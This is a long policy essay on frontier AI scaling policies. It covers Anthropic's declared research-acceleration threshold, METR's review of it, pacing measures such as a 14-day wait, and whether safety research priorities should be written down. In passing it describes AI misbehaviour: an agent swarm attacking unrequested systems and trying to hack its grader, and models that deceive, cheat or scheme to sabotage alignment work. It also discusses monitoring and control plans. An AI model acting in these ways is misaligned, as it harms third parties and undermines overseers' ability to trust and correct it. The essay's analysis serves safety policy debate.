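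If promises and reputation are not enough, a law can change developers' incentives directly. Williams and Freund argued in March 2026 that Anthropic, by its own reasoning, should be pushing harder for regulation than it was. Amodei replied to Calvin that Anthropic had played a key role in passing California's SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version. Amodei now proposes federal legislation that would include limits on the speed of AI progress.

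Anthropic's efforts have also drawn criticism. By October 2026, a federal bill drafted by the company had leaked. Mowshowitz found it stronger in some ways than a rival proposal, the Frontier Act, and weaker in others. He was not convinced it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

The central idea of the existing laws comes from the voluntary policies. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act's code of practice all call for frontier developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The laws also made reporting more regular. Williams and Freund compare Anthropic's Risk Reports with the quarterly assessments that California requires and the safety reports that developers submit under the EU code.

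These laws did not adopt the idea that all developers should stop at the same threshold. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, but the developer still writes much of that framework. In the example, the law would penalize a company for breaking its promise, which would be valuable if both companies had promised to pause. It does not constrain a company that promised very little, and it gives every company a reason to be careful about what it promises.

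Calvin criticised the separate document that Anthropic uses to comply with the law, because it contains no binding provisions on the models the company uses internally. OpenAI designed its own compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the baseline requirements of California's law and the EU code. When OpenAI published it in May 2026, the company said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that went beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Keeping the two kinds of document separate lets companies experiment with stricter voluntary measures, but regulators may be unable to enforce the companies' most demanding promises.

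None of the three laws requires a research plan. A developer must explain how it assesses and reduces risks, and it may have to do research to meet its own standards. But it does not have to name the safety questions it will study, rank them, or set aside staff or compute for them. If a developer reaches a threshold without knowing how to make its models safe, these laws can require it to describe and report on the problem, but the developer decides what research might solve it.

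## What followed when Anthropic met its research-acceleration threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research, though a crossing was becoming harder to rule out. Nine months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It published little of the evidence for that decision, and most of what outsiders know comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's data between August and October.

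### The Risk Reports of February and August

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how people at the company used the model.

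METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but thought Anthropic had not adequately supported it, because the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. It also asked for indicators that would reveal acceleration earlier.

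By Anthropic's next report, on August 14, its models were scoring close to the maximum on its best tests of individual tasks, so those tests were no longer useful. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production software.

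The main question was now whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but not yet twofold. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

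METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, so Anthropic's public statement of "less than two" was correct by 0.03. METR pointed out that "roughly two" would have been more informative, because "less than two" could also describe a company at 1.2 with years to prepare.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the risk from these models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

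Because of this distinction, Anthropic's policy did not require an outside review. The policy requires one only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had not designated any model as having crossed it. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for a review anyway but had not. METR did review the section, as part of a broader study that Anthropic had agreed to host.

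### METR's assessment

METR published the results of that study on November 5, the same day as its review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed some fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

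METR called its access unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying it saw measurements from both main stages of training, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica points out that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or use the unreleased models without restriction.

The main public measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks models' overall performance on benchmarks. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

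Outsiders could not easily have found this from released models, whose scores are also consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate was about 1.7 in the system card for a Claude Haiku model, and adding the newest internal models raised it to about 1.9. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.

The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier scores, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not have been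 surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3.

Much of AI research lacks the clear answers that these tasks have. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. Even so, the finding surprised informed people. According to Mowshowitz, who was not surprised himself, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

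METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers reported "signs of life". METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

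The public cannot check the most important steps in this argument. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is serious, since detailed evidence about what speeds up research could help a less careful rival speed up its own. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement about how much of the acceleration AI caused, which is the part of the finding that matters most for the threshold. Full publication might not have settled the question, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

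METR disclosed pressures on its independence. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

Midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety work. The check would have provided independent evidence of how much of its resources Anthropic gives to safety research while AI is speeding up its work. Anthropic has separately published its own snapshot of how it allocates compute, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

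### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Three weeks after METR's report, Tadepalli argued that METR had given AI too much of the credit. METR had ruled out training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute researchers use for experiments.

If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a sensible company buys more compute for testing them. If AI doubles researchers' output and the company doubles its research compute to match, Greenblatt's formula implies that algorithmic progress becomes twice as fast. The extra output alone would make progress 1.46 times as fast, and the extra compute multiplies that by 1.37. On a logarithmic scale, researchers' output accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%.

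When Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, AI's direct contribution falls to 44% of the acceleration, research compute accounts for 36%, and the remaining 20% has other causes. These figures come from Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. The summary also quotes an Anthropic researcher who supports the general picture, reporting that colleagues were no longer short of code and were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

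The calculation assumes that Anthropic could keep buying research compute at the same price. But it has to find more chips or divert them from training and paying customers, so each addition probably costs more than the last. A steep enough rise in cost would increase AI's share of the credit, but for that share to reach 80%, the cost of adding compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of the total.

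Tadepalli also assumes that Anthropic adjusted its compute quickly. The 80% figure could hold if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, but Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a leading developer were that slow. The figure could also hold if researchers' labour had about 90% of the weight in the formula instead of 55%, but Epoch AI's estimates suggest that companies spend less on research staff than on research compute.

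A figure for how much compute Anthropic gave to research over the past year would settle the matter. You estimates that Anthropic's total compute spending is growing fourfold a year, which leaves room for a large increase in research compute. But the total also covers training and serving customers, so it cannot show that research compute increased.

METR and Tadepalli may be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had given its researchers more to test, then AI caused that part of the speed-up too, and METR's figure makes sense. Someone trying to slow the process down would learn more from Tadepalli about what it depends on. He concludes that his analysis strengthens the case for regulations that limit research compute.

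The threshold is defined relative to the pace of progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. METR's central estimates are that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would then have been about 1.2 times the old one, and 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that. Taken literally, these estimates imply that AI has not doubled the pace of progress, though their ranges are wide enough to include a doubling.

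Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the study, concluded from the same report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She thought this was the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Anthropic staff informally estimated that internal models sped up their work about twelvefold, close to the tenfold gain Cotra had estimated from the pace of progress. These self-reports are weak evidence, for the reasons METR gave in criticising the February survey.

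### How Anthropic met a threshold that its newest model had not

Anthropic announced its decision in the documents it was filing to sell shares to the public. In the first version, on October 26, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it declared the threshold met, citing its overall pace of progress and "what we expect from future models".

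Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Both statements can be true because there are two routes to the threshold. One depends on whether a single model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, and according to the system card, Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to that. The other depends on the pace of progress across successive models. If Anthropic used to need a year to improve its models by a certain amount and now needs six months, its pace has doubled, even if none of those models could run the research without people.

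Benchmark results also lag behind the research they reflect. A finished model's score reflects research that staff did in the preceding months with the help of older models. If Anthropic waited for the scores to show a clear doubling, it would make its safety decision after the faster research had taken place, so the policy lets it act on what it expects.

A warning threshold is meant to prompt early action, and Anthropic deserves some credit for not waiting until the evidence was beyond dispute. But outsiders can test a claim about past benchmark scores more easily than a forecast, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when, so other developers have little to compare their own forecasts with.

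### What the policy required and what Anthropic chose

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Much of the work in its plan for automated research was already under way, and its promises to delay depend on its competitors. Anthropic wrote in the November 10 filing that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

The measures that slow Anthropic down came from outside its responsible scaling policy. On November 30, Dario Amodei published the second of two essays on "pacing", meaning slowing the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up. He presents the company's actions as voluntary first steps towards rules he would like to see in law, and hopes to formalise them over time.

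| Measure | Required or chosen | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Central logs of critical AI development, searched by AI | In the policy's plan | What people and AI systems can do unnoticed |
| Security projects, alignment assessments and jailbreak testing | In the policy's plan | What some of the researchers study |
| Outside evaluators working inside the company | Chosen | Who can check Anthropic's safety practices |
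| A 14-day wait before a new frontier model works on capabilities research | Chosen | When a model can help build its successors |
| A delay of at least six weeks in pretraining | Chosen | When the first and largest stage of training goes ahead |
| A pause in general releases of new advanced models | Chosen | Who can use the models |
| Possible human approval of some research decisions | Chosen, if adopted | Who makes the decisions |

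Only the research planned in the policy itself specifies a question to study. The chosen measures control time, access and authority. They could all help safety researchers, but a company could carry them all out without changing what those researchers work on.

Anthropic paused releases so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Keeping a model from the public prevents outsiders from misusing it, but does not address the danger the threshold describes, because Anthropic's own staff can still use the model to build a better one.

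The pretraining delay affects the pace of progress more directly. At twice the old pace, a six-week halt would lose as much progress as a twelve-week halt used to. The actual loss is probably smaller, because researchers can keep improving methods and existing models while they wait, and can apply what they learn to the next training run. Human approval might improve safety more than either measure if it covered decisions that an AI system could use to influence its successors, but its value would depend on whether the approvers understood those decisions.

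### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei had set out his reasons in September, before Anthropic met the threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

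Amodei's other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

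He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others and has since begun working with outside evaluators. These evaluators can check whether a company is keeping its promises, which rivals would need to know before slowing down.

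Amodei also thought that people calling for a pause in 2023 had no good plan for using the time, because the models of that period were too weak to show the faults that worried people. He compared learning about alignment from those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

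This explains why time is more valuable now than in 2023, and it names a field of research and the material to study. It is much less specific than the rules about when a model may be used. Alignment research includes training models to behave well, detecting hidden goals and testing whether audits can be fooled, and a company with an extra year would have to decide how much time to give each.

In November, Amodei proposed that legislation include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and a wider system for pacing frontier AI development. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen this period substantially.

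### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's own waiting period is much shorter. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. Amodei calls this an experiment and a "first small step" towards the speed limit. As worded, the rule allows staff to use the new model for safety research from the first day but does not require them to.

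Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposed that Anthropic would lose the ability to control its models after six more generations of Claude, and that all progress would stop during each wait. The waits would then total 84 days.

Even that is generous, because research would continue with the older models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives an idea of how much difference a newer model makes. The study randomly assigned people to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

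If a new model sped up all of a company's research by that factor, 14 days without it would delay research by only about six days. Over six generations, the delay would total about five weeks. The pilot covered a single programming task, and the speedup across all research is probably smaller, which would make the delay even shorter. Anthropic would need a great many such waits to gain the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

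A 14-day wait could still be useful if Anthropic spent it testing the model before letting it work on its successors. But the policy gives the company 30 days to publish a risk analysis after finding that an in-house model is significantly riskier. If both periods began on the same day, the model could start capabilities research 16 days before the analysis was due. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants written into law would leave time for Anthropic to publish the analysis and for outsiders to respond.

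Amodei is starting with a 14-day wait partly because he regards it as a trial. Häggström adds that Amodei is unwilling to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. A short wait is one way to approach the problem of pausing alone. Anthropic loses little if rivals ignore it, and can learn how such a rule works in practice before asking others to accept a stricter one.

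Häggström rejects this reasoning. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do. He wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger. Amodei replies in his essay that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

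The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely safety work is to succeed. Short delays are worthwhile, and a longer coordinated one is better, if a few more months of alignment research would make the next models safe, but 14 days and 90 days are both far too short if nobody knows how to do that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is closer to Häggström. He thinks Amodei has to assume that careful engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

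OpenAI issued a statement on November 30, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, and Mowshowitz counts OpenAI as also wanting to pace. Agreement in principle makes coordination more plausible, but Amodei warned in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

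## The argument that these policies leave research priorities open

If developers agree to slow down, each still has to decide what its researchers and AI systems will do with the extra time. Cotra told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that society should then move as much AI labour as it can from improving AI to protecting people against it. A company can put any share of its AI labour, from none to all, into building better AI, so it has options between racing and stopping.

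A developer could settle that share in its responsible scaling policy, before competitive pressure is at its worst. The criticism that developers have not done so rests on four premises:

1. Past the research-acceleration threshold, AI does much of a developer's research.
2. The safety case that the developer then has to make needs results that do not exist yet.
3. Unless the developer decides otherwise, most of the new research labour goes to capabilities, meaning work that makes models more able.
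4. Thresholds and safeguards limit what a developer may do with a model, but they do not direct its research.

If all four are true, the policy leaves open a choice that decides whether the developer can meet the policy's own demands.

### Who makes each step

No single author makes the whole argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith bases his part of it on the growing role of AI labour. Alongside recursive self-improvement, he describes a second feedback loop, in which AI systems help people make the next generation safe enough to use. He thinks that, at least if alignment is hard and nobody holds capabilities back for long, disaster is likely unless safety research can benefit from AI labour about as much as capabilities research does. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) gives a commercial reason to expect so much AI labour: competition may push companies to hand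 most of their software research to AI agents.

Most of the evidence that important results are missing comes from the people who wrote the policies. In 2023, METR and Anthropic both expected that the higher levels of danger might require scientific breakthroughs. Anthropic still writes in version 3.4 of its policy that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

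Cotra argues that the new labour would go mostly to capabilities. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her in October 2025, says every major AI company has the same safety plan, which is to use powerful AI to work out how to make AI safe. Cotra pointed out that none had committed to giving safety a particular fraction of its AI or human labour once AI was speeding up research. She thought the plan was more likely to fail because companies never redirected enough labour to safety than because alignment proved too hard. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people might put only 100 of them, or one in a thousand, on safety, even if that was more safety researchers than it had before.

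Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, comes closest to saying that the policies don't direct research. His *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) calls them a great step in the right direction but not detailed enough to serve as plans. Davidson's ratio of alignment compute to capabilities compute comes closer to a remedy, but he did not argue that a developer's safety case would fail without it.

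### Why faster research alone does not help

Even if AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up capabilities research, the company gains nothing, because the next dangerous capability arrives sooner.

Let s be the share of a company's research that goes to safety, and T the number of years until the next dangerous level of capability at the old pace. If all research now runs a times as fast, the company reaches that level in T/a years. The safety work it does by then is:

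s × a × (T/a) = s × T

The speed-up cancels out. The company does each year's safety work a times as fast but has only 1/a of the time.

Suppose a company does 100 units of research a year, six of them on safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work used a similar share of its research compute during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Suppose also that the next dangerous capability level is two years away at the old pace.

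| What changes | Years until the next level | Safety work per year | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 6 units | 12 units |
| All research runs twice as fast | 1 | 12 units | 12 units |
| Capabilities research runs twice as fast, safety research 1.2 times | 1 | 7.2 units | 7.2 units |
| All research runs twice as fast, and half of it goes to safety | 1.88 | 100 units | 188 units |

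When safety research speeds up less, the company reaches the next level having done 40% less safety work. To get back to 12 units, it would have to raise safety's share from 6% to almost 10%.

The last row shows that the share matters much more than the speed. Moving research to safety means the company does more safety work each year and takes longer to reach the dangerous level. Capabilities research falls from 94 units to 50, so the wait grows from 1 year to 1.88 years. The real gain would be smaller than in the table, because a safety team that grew eightfold overnight would run short of good projects and supervisors, and capabilities research would probably lose its least productive work first.

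Safety research could also speed up more than capabilities research, because much of it needs less compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, four times the labour makes capabilities research about 2.1 times as fast if compute stays the same. If labour mattered more in safety research, with an exponent of 0.8 instead of 0.55, that research would become about three times as fast. The company would then do 17 units of safety work before the next level, five more than without AI.

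*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* considers this advantage and still forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does. The main reason is that capabilities researchers can more easily tell whether they have succeeded. The forecast is tentative, since the author spent about a week on it and averaged personal ratings with those of AI models. It makes the 1.2-fold case plausible but not likely.

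Some safety work doesn't speed up at all when AI progress does. Outside reviewers have 30 days to comment on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. If AI progress doubles in speed, AI advances as far in those 30 days as it used to in 60.

None of this shows that 12 units of work are too few. If they would have been enough at the old pace, they are still enough when everything runs twice as fast. But a company that was already short of safety results can't count on faster research to supply them in time.

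### Hobbhahn's plan and what developers have published since

In January 2025, Hobbhahn complained that there was no detailed public plan for what to do if powerful AI arrives soon. He thought it plausible that by 2027 an AI system could replace a top researcher at a leading company. He asked what he should tell a company to do if it fully believed this and was willing to follow his plan, but would not accept a delay of more than three months.

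He thought the company had to achieve at least two things. By the time AI could replace a top researcher, the company's model weights had to be safe from leading state hackers, at RAND's SL4 or higher. And the first AI that greatly sped up alignment research must not be successfully scheming, which means secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate. The company would be relying on that AI to make later models safe, and a scheming AI could sabotage the work.

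Hobbhahn put the work towards these goals in two layers. The top layer contained:

- keeping models' written reasoning readable and true to how they actually reach their decisions;
- monitoring that reasoning, and the models' actions, in detail;
- control, which means restricting a model so that it can't do serious harm even if it wants to;
- learning when and why models scheme;
- better tests of what models can do and tend to do;
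- physical security and cybersecurity.

The order depended partly on whether researchers found that models' reasoning stayed readable. If it did, monitoring it would be the main defence, with control as the backup; otherwise, control would come first. To keep reasoning readable, Hobbhahn wanted developers to accept roughly double the cost in ordinary uses, and up to five times the cost where the stakes were high.

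He put interpretability and scalable oversight (the study of how people can supervise systems that outperform them) in the second layer. He wanted this work to continue, but he thought it was too risky to wait for the fundamentals with only two or three years left. Other researchers would order the list differently, and a published plan lets them argue about the order.

Hobbhahn called his plan a sketch and listed its faults. He had not said how much risk a company should accept or how much to spend on reducing that risk. He had layered defences without evidence that they would fail for different reasons. He thought each section could be a 50-page report.

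Developers have since published more, including Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. By April 2, 2026, Anthropic had launched its moonshot security projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for each. In September, Anthropic published a snapshot of how it divides its compute.

Hobbhahn's complaint therefore no longer accurately describes Anthropic's safety goals. It still applies to how work is divided between safety and capabilities, because a snapshot only records where compute went in one week and is not a commitment. Outsiders have offered more direction on this point than developers have. IFP, an American think tank, describes a "paced" form of automated research that would direct effort towards making further automation safer, either by improving models or by making society more resilient. Under this definition, AI could still improve much faster than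 it does today.

### How soon the problem arises

Anthropic has declared its threshold met, but AI doesn't yet do most of the company's research without people. Cotra suggested that AI might become very good at capabilities research and little else. In that case, a company would have no useful AI labour to move to safety research, even if its policy required it to.

She thought this outcome could be avoided, because a company can use AI that is good at AI research to work on the gaps in AI's own skills. It could, for example, have its models build a system that is better at defending against pandemics. This is a choice of research priority, and a company has to make it early for the new system to arrive in time. So the criticism applies even if AI hasn't yet replaced the researchers, because companies need to decide before that happens.

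The need for new results may also be less urgent than it sounds. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy allows an early safety case about sabotage to be fairly simple and to rest mainly on what models can't do. A model that can't commit serious sabotage unnoticed is safe in this respect even if nobody can read its intentions.

The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable. For automated research, Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards". A developer can rely on its models' limits for a while, but it needs a better safety argument by the time those limits disappear. If capabilities advance twice as fast, it has half as long to find one.

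### Whether companies would make the switch without a rule

A company might reasonably give safety a small share of its research today and a much larger one later. Present models are less dangerous than future ones, and better models will make better safety researchers, so the same amount of research may improve safety more if the company waits. Carlsmith takes a version of this view seriously, describing a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to transform safety research but not yet able to overpower humanity. If people can hold back AI development for only a limited time, he thinks there is a good case for doing so at that stage.

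He also sees why people distrust the idea. A company that races toward a threshold while promising to stop at the last moment may not stop, and racing itself makes stopping harder. Cotra's worry is more practical. Large companies find it hard to change suddenly, and this change would have to come when competition was most intense. She would prefer companies to increase safety's share gradually as AI improves, so that the final change is small.

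The argument for waiting therefore supports setting a schedule. A company that intends to give safety 6% of its research now and 50% later can write down what would trigger the increase. If it won't, outsiders have little reason to believe the increase will come.

### Whether a limit on scaling already directs research

The best objection to this criticism is that a good scaling policy doesn't need a research plan. If a company isn't allowed to build its next model until it can show that the model is safe, it has a strong incentive to find out how. Its researchers know more about the problem than the people who draft its policy, so the policy can set the standard and leave the method to them. Anthropic had this in mind when it described its original policy as "an internal forcing function". It hoped that making safeguards a requirement for training and launching models would lead everyone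 in a growing company to take them seriously.

The incentive to make safety research succeed was strongest while Anthropic's limit was unilateral. Without a needed safety result, the company could in principle have had to stop its main business, so even its capabilities researchers would have wanted the safety team to succeed.

Version 3.0 removed most of this pressure. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Karnofsky considered the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and preferred aspirational goals. Anthropic can now go ahead without the missing result if it is in a tight race with at least one careless rival, reports the risk, and explains why the benefits justify it.

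Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, but its lead may be too short for that promise to matter much. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous critic CA23 infers that the company means to build the most capable AI it can control and then pause to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. In the earlier example, with all research running at twice the old pace, the company does about 17 units of research in a month. The pause yields one unit of safety work if safety keeps its 6% share, but all 17 if everyone moves to safety, which is more safety work than the company would otherwise do in the whole year before the next level. With so little time, it matters a great deal whether the company has decided in advance what everyone will work on.

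Even a strict limit would have been an incomplete guide to research priorities, because it rewards a company for producing an argument that its own decision-makers accept. The quickest way to produce one may be to find a favourable test or interpret a threshold narrowly. A strict limit would work better alongside a research plan, because the limit would give researchers a reason to succeed and the plan would make it harder to answer an easier question instead.

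### Whether priorities should be written down and published

A fixed list of research questions would go out of date quickly, especially if AI is changing the field. A company bound to an old list might waste months on a method that had already failed. Anthropic similarly found that lists of required safeguards for future models were too rigid.

This is a good argument against setting priorities for years ahead, but a company can revise its priorities on a schedule. Anthropic replaced its moonshot goal less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, and nobody seems to have found the change disruptive. A plan can also specify when to change course. Under Hobbhahn's, a company would switch from monitoring to control if models' reasoning stopped being readable. Reviews should become more frequent as research speeds up. If the pace doubles, a plan that needed an update every six months will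 need one every three.

Others would accept a research plan but keep it out of the scaling policy, as Anthropic already does. Anthropic keeps its goals in the Roadmap so that the policy can stay focused on its most central measures. This separation helps because researchers can correct the plan without asking the board to approve a new policy.

Where research priorities are written down matters less than how the policy and the Roadmap are connected. When Anthropic declared its research threshold met, no rule required it to change the Roadmap, give safety a larger share of research, or explain why the existing share was enough. One sentence in the policy could create that duty and leave the details to the Roadmap. Readers could check the result in the Risk Reports, where Anthropic must already discuss changes to the Roadmap and any goals it has missed.

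Publishing a detailed plan could also help rivals. Some safety research makes models more useful, and competitors might learn where to look from a list of a company's most promising methods. Anthropic's redactions in METR's case show how seriously it takes this risk, but a plan would reveal much less than the evidence it redacted. For example, a rival would learn little about how to train a better model from knowing that a company gives a fifth of its research to detecting hidden goals.

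If a rival does copy a safety method, the public usually benefits. Hobbhahn wanted companies to publish their plans without the secret parts and to show outside experts more under confidentiality agreements. Anthropic does something similar with the Roadmap. All its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the full version, while the public sees a redacted one. Cotra would not want companies to confide only in a government office. When discussing evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, she doubted that even 50 officials could interpret it quickly enough and thought a wider scientific debate would do better.

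A last objection is that nobody knows which research will work, so trying several independent approaches is better than following one agenda. If three companies each try a different method with a 50% chance of success, and the methods succeed or fail independently, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one works. If all three follow the same agenda, and it has a 50% chance of success, they succeed or fail together and the chance stays at 50%. A standard list written by regulators or an industry body could do harm by steering companies toward the same agenda. It might also favour what researchers can already measure over the questions that matter most.

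The arithmetic is a reason for companies to have different plans, though, not to have none. Companies that choose their priorities in private can easily choose the same ones, since they hire from the same small field and read the same papers. If each published its priorities, they could see where they overlapped, and funders could support what everyone had neglected. Hobbhahn wanted a similar check within a single company. He asked for evidence that its defences have unrelated weaknesses, for example from tests of whether a monitor that reads a model's outputs misses the same cases as one that examines its internal workings.

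### What a research-priorities clause would have to contain

Hobbhahn's plan supplies questions and an order, and Davidson's ratio supplies a share. A clause that could guide a company through automated research would need both, together with someone to carry it out and a way to tell whether it had worked. It would have five parts:

- **Questions.** The company would name what it needs to find out, in terms specific enough to have an answer. "Improve alignment" is a field of work. "Can our monitors catch a model that is trying to weaken its successor's safety training?" is a question, and the safety case depends on the answer.

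- **Order.** The company would say which questions come first and which results would change the order. A sensible rule is to start with whatever the next safety case will rely on most. For a company about to hand research to AI, that probably means checking whether it can trust the AI's safety research before using a great deal of it.

- **Share of resources.** The company would state how much staff time, compute and AI labour the work gets, and how the share rises as AI takes over more research. Cotra would want separate figures for people, for running models and for further training, because a company could look generous on one and stingy on the others. She also warned that a legal quota would be hard to enforce, since regulators would have to decide what counts as safety research. A company can reduce this problem by attaching resources to its named questions. It could also reserve each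 new model for safety research for its first month, as *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* suggests, which would go further than Anthropic's 14-day wait.

- **An owner.** One person would answer for the plan and have the authority to take compute from other teams. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already has to see that the policy gets sufficient resources. That duty covers carrying out the policy as written, so the clause would have to extend it to the research the policy depends on.

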